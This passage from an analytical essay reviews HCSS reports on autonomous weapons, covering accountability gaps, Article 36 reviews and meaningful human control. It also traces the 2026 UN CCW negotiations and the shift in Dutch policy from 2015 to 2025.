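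No international system of this kind exists, and Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal find it hard to imagine one in which people could sue states. In the second report, Chavannes and colleagues suggest that states could compensate victims while they build the trust needed for agreements on AWS. But war torts would also be new international law, and the governments that oppose a treaty would have to consent to them. Chavannes and colleagues don't explain why these governments would accept liability sooner than restrictions.

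The two reports also seem to contradict each other. The first concludes that no body of law "fully suffices" to establish accountability, while the second, from a few months later, states in a heading that existing regulation suffices. These claims are partly about different things, because IHL sets out what an armed force may do with a weapon, whereas the accountability gap concerns who answers for the result. The second report also describes this gap at length, and its claim that existing regulation suffices summarises what many people said at the workshop.

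Tailored rules would narrow the accountability gap. If standing orders required a named officer to approve every software update, an officer who knowingly skipped the check might count as reckless. But guidelines cannot create criminal intent where everyone acted carefully, or give victims a court in which to claim damages. The claim that "existing regulation suffices" is wrong about accountability by the standard of Chavannes's own earlier report.

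A ban would not completely close the accountability gap either. A person who picks a target on the basis of a faulty computer display may also lack criminal intent, and soldiers using ordinary weapons make honest mistakes that no court punishes. A ban would ensure that somebody made the decision and can explain it, but the co-authors concede slightly too much when they say it could solve the problem of accountability.

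### Reviews, standards and willing partners

The second report makes ten recommendations, five domestic and five international. The most important legal tool among them is the Article 36 review. Chavannes and colleagues found that only a few states had a formal procedure for it, and that even the Netherlands struggled to adapt its own to AWS. They blamed unclear guidelines and a lack of political will. They want more states to carry out reviews, and experienced states to share what they have learned. Such reviews can stop an unlawful weapon before an army buys it. But each government judges its own weapons, often with little transparency, and the United States is not a party to the protocol that requires the reviews.

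At home, governments should check their own compliance and publish regularly updated guidance on how IHL applies to AWS. They should also write codes of conduct for contractors, in the form of context-specific manuals that translate military objectives into technical requirements and state who is responsible for what. Armed forces should keep testing whether a system's settings suit the place where they will use it. The remaining domestic recommendations are that ministries hire technical experts where necessary and that military personnel work closely with manufacturers and policymakers.

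The co-authors also see a role for technical safeguards. "Explainable AI" might show an operator that the system is 99.9% certain an object is a face. An "ethical governor" is a separate program that checks whether an attack complies with IHL and then whether it follows orders, and blocks it if it fails either check. Neither safeguard removes the main difficulty. An operator who knows that an object is a face still doesn't know whether the person is a lawful target, and the governor's programmers would have to turn legal judgment into code, which the co-authors consider an unsolved problem.

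They want the Netherlands and similar countries to promote Article 36 reviews abroad, turn good domestic standards into international ones, and share what they have learned with other states and the public. A "coalition of the willing" could share the cost of verifying new technology, with support from an international network of researchers. Civilian standards matter because armed forces buy so much from private companies. When the co-authors wrote, China was leading the drafting of facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

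A few governments could start on all this without waiting for Russia or the United States. That makes the programme easier to begin than a treaty negotiated by consensus, but not necessarily more effective. The 2024 essay rejects self-regulation by industry and reliance on non-binding principles when lives are at stake. Chavannes and colleagues admit that states which ignore the rules go on developing AWS and leave the others at a disadvantage. A coalition of willing states has the same weakness as a treaty without the major powers. The programme and a treaty are also compatible, since states that signed a treaty would still need reviews and technical standards to carry it out.

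Neither a ban nor existing law deals well with the spread of the technology. The co-authors noticed an apparent gap in the existing rules on proliferation. The main regime they discuss is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which participating states keep a list of sensitive goods and voluntarily share information about exports. Facial recognition software can help turn a small civilian drone into a weapon, and a supplier can transfer that software through cloud computing. The co-authors call for continual updates to the Wassenaar list, but none of their ten recommendations mentions export controls. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to prohibit development and production as well as use, partly because AWS need no rare materials and are easier to mass-produce than nuclear weapons. For the same reasons, such a prohibition would be very hard for inspectors to verify.

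## The UN talks and Dutch policy

By early 2020, Chavannes and colleagues thought the UN talks in Geneva had stalled because states meant different things by "meaningful human control" and key participants did not want to give up weapons they might need later. A shared definition could resolve the first problem, but it would not persuade governments that don't want to be bound.

### What the major powers wanted

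The co-authors noted that the United States spoke of an "appropriate level of human judgement" and the United Kingdom of an "intelligent partnership". These terms differ in substance from meaningful human control. A commander can exercise judgement before launch but be unable to stop the weapon afterwards, and "partnership" does not specify how much of the work the machine does. Delegations also disagreed about whether control covers the whole life of a weapon or only one stage, such as targeting.

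Israel has also preferred to speak of human judgment. China supported a ban on use, but its 2018 position paper for the GGE defined the weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost no existing system. Among other things, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once it had started and able to learn by itself. Russia's military chief of staff had expressed interest in a robotised unit.

Chavannes and colleagues explained these positions by what each government stood to gain. States with advanced technology industries profit from military innovation and watch their adversaries' programmes closely. The United States also argued that AWS could reduce civilian casualties. Smaller states that could not compete with advanced armed forces pushed for stricter rules, also out of self-interest. Chavannes and colleagues listed Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Pakistan and Venezuela among the states interested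 in a full ban.

### Eleven principles and a possible protocol

The GGE had nevertheless agreed on 11 Guiding Principles by 2019. They state that IHL applies fully to these weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should assess risks during design and testing. The principles are not binding and do not use the phrase "meaningful human control". France and Germany opened them for wider endorsement in September 2019.

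Chavannes and colleagues recognized that some of the states investing in AWS offered these principles as an alternative to more regulation, because the principles answered ethical concerns without slowing innovation. They still recommended the principles as a possible starting point for clarifying existing law and getting more states to comply with it. This makes sense for a principle such as the one on legal reviews, since other states can ask a government that endorsed it to describe its review procedure, although nothing happens if the government declines to answer.

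The report also mentions a stronger option, an additional protocol to the CCW that would formalise MHC. The co-authors expected any such rules to take an "if-then" form, with the required human involvement depending on the situation. An invented example is a rule that might allow a ship's defences to fire at missiles under supervision but require a person to approve any attack in a city. They noted that support for a protocol came mainly from smaller and middle powers and civil society groups, but they did not call for one in any of their ten recommendations.

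### The text of September 2026

The stalled talks moved forward in 2023, when the CCW's members told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The group then met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. From 2024 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised after each round of discussion. By 2025, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, this draft prohibited the use of weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and set obligations for their whole life cycle.

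Support for negotiating a treaty grew as the draft text developed. At the September 2025 session, 42 states said in a joint statement that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes the statement as a highlight of the session. By August 2026, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the international campaign for a treaty.

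On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted its final report by consensus. The report defines a lethal AWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without an operator intervening. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It also depends on who chooses the targets. If the people planning an attack choose a particular enemy formation, that counts as a specific group of targets, which the definition treats separately. A weapon that chooses its own targets from a general class, such as any radar in an area, does not fall outside the definition on this ground.

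The definition may still be hard to apply to a network of sensors, software and weapons whose roles change during an operation. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, considers such networks. A sensor that merely *could* feed information to an autonomous weapon might count as part of that weapon and need an Article 36 review. Chavannes and colleagues raised almost the same problem in 2020, when they wrote that nobody knew whether such reviews should cover unarmed technology that assists targeting, and six years of talks have not settled it.

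States also agreed only partly on human control. Delegates who described the final text spoke of "control and human judgment", without "meaningful" or "context-appropriate" before it. A side event that week, listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The United States praised the paragraphs on control as a critical advance. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that these paragraphs created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. A few days later, at a meeting to prepare the November conference, Russia said each state should decide for itself what form control takes.

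The first part of the co-authors' diagnosis still holds. Governments agreed on wording partly because each could keep interpreting it in its own way.

The transcript of that preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared from the compromise text. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified systems, limits on systems changing their own mission parameters, and how accountability would work in practice. Those omissions matter a great deal for weapons that learn or receive software updates, which the 2019 report had identified as a particular danger. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued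 that the text understated the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### What happened in November

The CCW's 128 members had to decide on the next step at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by Thursday evening all the proposal's operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the supporters of a treaty began to make concessions. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and at about two in the morning on Saturday the draft wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

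Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Both had been removed by half past three. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left the instrument's legal status open.

Governments and campaigners described the result differently. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed the mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the weapons as a significant step forward. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the ministry's statement beside a news report that nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban. CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) reports a pledge to develop new rules within two years and names Israel as an opponent alongside the United States and Russia. Løvold, who works for Lex International, thinks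 states that are serious about protecting people will have to go elsewhere. Elke Schwarz, the critic of MHC who reviewed the 2019 report, said the outcome raised doubts about the negotiating framework itself.

The Swiss ministry is right that the members now have a drafting mandate, which they lacked before. But they are still far from a treaty, because the legal force of what they would draft is unknown and every participant has a veto.

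These events support the second part of the co-authors' diagnosis more strongly than the first. If the meaning of human control had been the main obstacle, the September text should have made the November talks easier, but in the final hours the dispute was about whether to negotiate at all. Russia had already said in September that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. The United States had been more constructive, proposing a multi-year mandate with subgroups on legal and technical issues. But it wanted that work to clarify existing law and opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

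Their explanation leaves out the consensus rule. A few reluctant powerful states can stay out of any treaty, but they can stop everyone else from negotiating one only because the CCW gives each member a veto. The same reluctance has had much less effect in the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AWS in December 2023 by 152 votes to four, and a second a year later by 166 to three. The second led to consultations in New York in May 2025. In November 2025, a committee of the Assembly approved a further resolution by 156 votes to five. The United States, which had supported the first resolution, voted against this one.

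The resolutions are not binding, but they show that a treaty process outside the CCW could find enough participants to begin. They don't show that the major producers would join. Not all supporters of a treaty want to move the talks out of Geneva. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September 2026 and warned in the same speech against moving the talks elsewhere. The landmine treaty, one of the main precedents for negotiating without the major powers, has also lost some of its appeal. ThePrint reports that European states have withdrawn from it because of threats from Russia.

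In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The chair of the GGE had already conceded in March that this deadline would realistically be missed.

### How Dutch policy changed

The Netherlands began trying to define acceptable autonomy before HCSS began writing about it. In October 2015 two advisory bodies, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on public international law, published joint advice called *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control*. They defined an AWS as a weapon that, after a human decides to deploy it, selects and engages targets matching criteria set in advance, and whose attack nobody can stop once it has begun. The definition in the 2019 HCSS report is broader because it includes weapons that an operator can override.

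The advisers thought such a weapon could still be under human control. They considered what they called the wider loop, the whole military process of choosing a target and planning an attack. During that process, people can decide which weapon to use, where and for how long, and estimate the harm to civilians. The advisers argued that if those judgments are sound, a weapon may be under meaningful control even though nobody supervises its final moments. Wood later made a similar argument about an anti-tank weapon, and both arguments depend heavily on the planners' foresight.

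In 2015 the AIV and CAVV advised against a moratorium, a temporary halt to development. They thought it unworkable, partly because much of the technology came from civilian industry and had peaceful uses. The government accepted their main conclusions in 2016. It rejected weapons outside meaningful human control, but did not support a moratorium and relied on existing law. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal cited the 2015 advice when they wrote that the Netherlands did not seek to give machines absolute authority.

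The advisers had recommended that the government revisit the subject after five years, and in December 2021 they published a second report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Importance of Regulation and Investment*. They now recommended prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and regulating partially autonomous ones. The government broadly agreed in 2022. That July it joined Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden in proposing this two-tier approach to the GGE. Under their proposal, states would outlaw systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate the rest so that armed forces used them in accordance with IHL.

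This was a real change in diplomacy, turning a national refusal into a proposed international prohibition, but it might affect weapons much less. Hardly any government admits to wanting a weapon completely outside human control, so a state could accept the first tier without giving up any weapon it planned to buy. The approach would restrain armed forces only if the treaty defined human control or the second tier set demanding rules. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC favour stricter two-tier proposals, which would also prohibit AWS that target people.

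The Netherlands also chaired the GGE from 2024. In a post reproduced in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, welcomed the consensus of September 2026 as an important step that the country had "helped shape". But a chair has to find language that every delegation can accept, so the text is poor evidence of what the Dutch government would have written on its own.

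The Netherlands' statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in the autumn of 2025, *UNGA 1C80*, is a better guide. In it, the government says that autonomous capabilities are a military necessity and that their development and use must respect IHL. Where existing law does not suffice, it asks for "clear and technology-agnostic measures", meaning rules not tied to a particular technology. It says these measures would help industry as well as protect the legal order.

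The Netherlands has also worked outside the treaty talks. In February 2023 it co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) with South Korea in The Hague. REAIM covers all military uses of AI, including planning and intelligence, and its declarations are voluntary. That made it easier to attract governments, but their support has been uneven. China endorsed the call to action from The Hague but declined to endorse the more detailed document from the second summit, held in Seoul in 2024.

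### Where the reports and the government agree

| Issue | The HCSS reports, 2019–2020 | Dutch policy at that time | Dutch policy since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of MHC | No agreed definition; perhaps not the best frame for regulation | The main test of an acceptable weapon, applied to the whole targeting process | Human control separates prohibited from regulated weapons |
| Life cycle | Control at every stage, from design to disposal | Emphasis on targeting, with attention to design and testing | As GGE chair, oversaw a text with measures for several stages |
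| Prohibition | Better use of existing law is more feasible than a total ban | No ban or moratorium | Prohibit weapons completely outside human control |
| New binding rules | A CCW protocol is one option, but not a recommendation | Existing law is the basis | New measures where existing law falls short |
| Article 36 reviews | More states should carry them out and share experience | Carries out its own reviews and supports wider use | Still part of the Dutch approach |
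| Standards with like-minded states | A coalition of the willing | Cooperation through the CCW | Joint proposals in the GGE, and the REAIM summits |

The reports were closest to the government's position on practical safeguards. In 2015, advisers asked the government to apply "morally responsible engineering" when it buys autonomous weapons, so that designers consider ethical questions from the start. They also called for realistic tests and ethical training for commanders. Chavannes and colleagues called for the same three measures in 2020, in very similar words. The HCSS reports went further by considering human control during manufacturing, maintenance and disposal, whereas the advisers had concentrated on the planning of attacks.

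They differed more over MHC itself. Dutch policy treated the concept as the answer to the problem, while Chavannes and her co-authors wondered whether it was holding up the talks. The GGE's later history gives some support to both views. Delegates made progress once they had a detailed text to work on, which fits the co-authors' preference for practical measures. But they could not avoid the subject of human control, which became one of the central requirements of the September 2026 report.

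The government has moved away from the position on prohibition that it shared with the reports in 2020. Their positions differ less than the table suggests, because the co-authors assessed a *total* ban, which the Netherlands has never proposed. A prohibition limited to weapons outside any human control would be compatible with almost everything the reports recommend. But it would be new law, whereas the co-authors wanted to clarify existing rules. In its 2025 statement, the Netherlands made new measures conditional on a gap in the law, and the accountability gap described in the 2019 report would be one.
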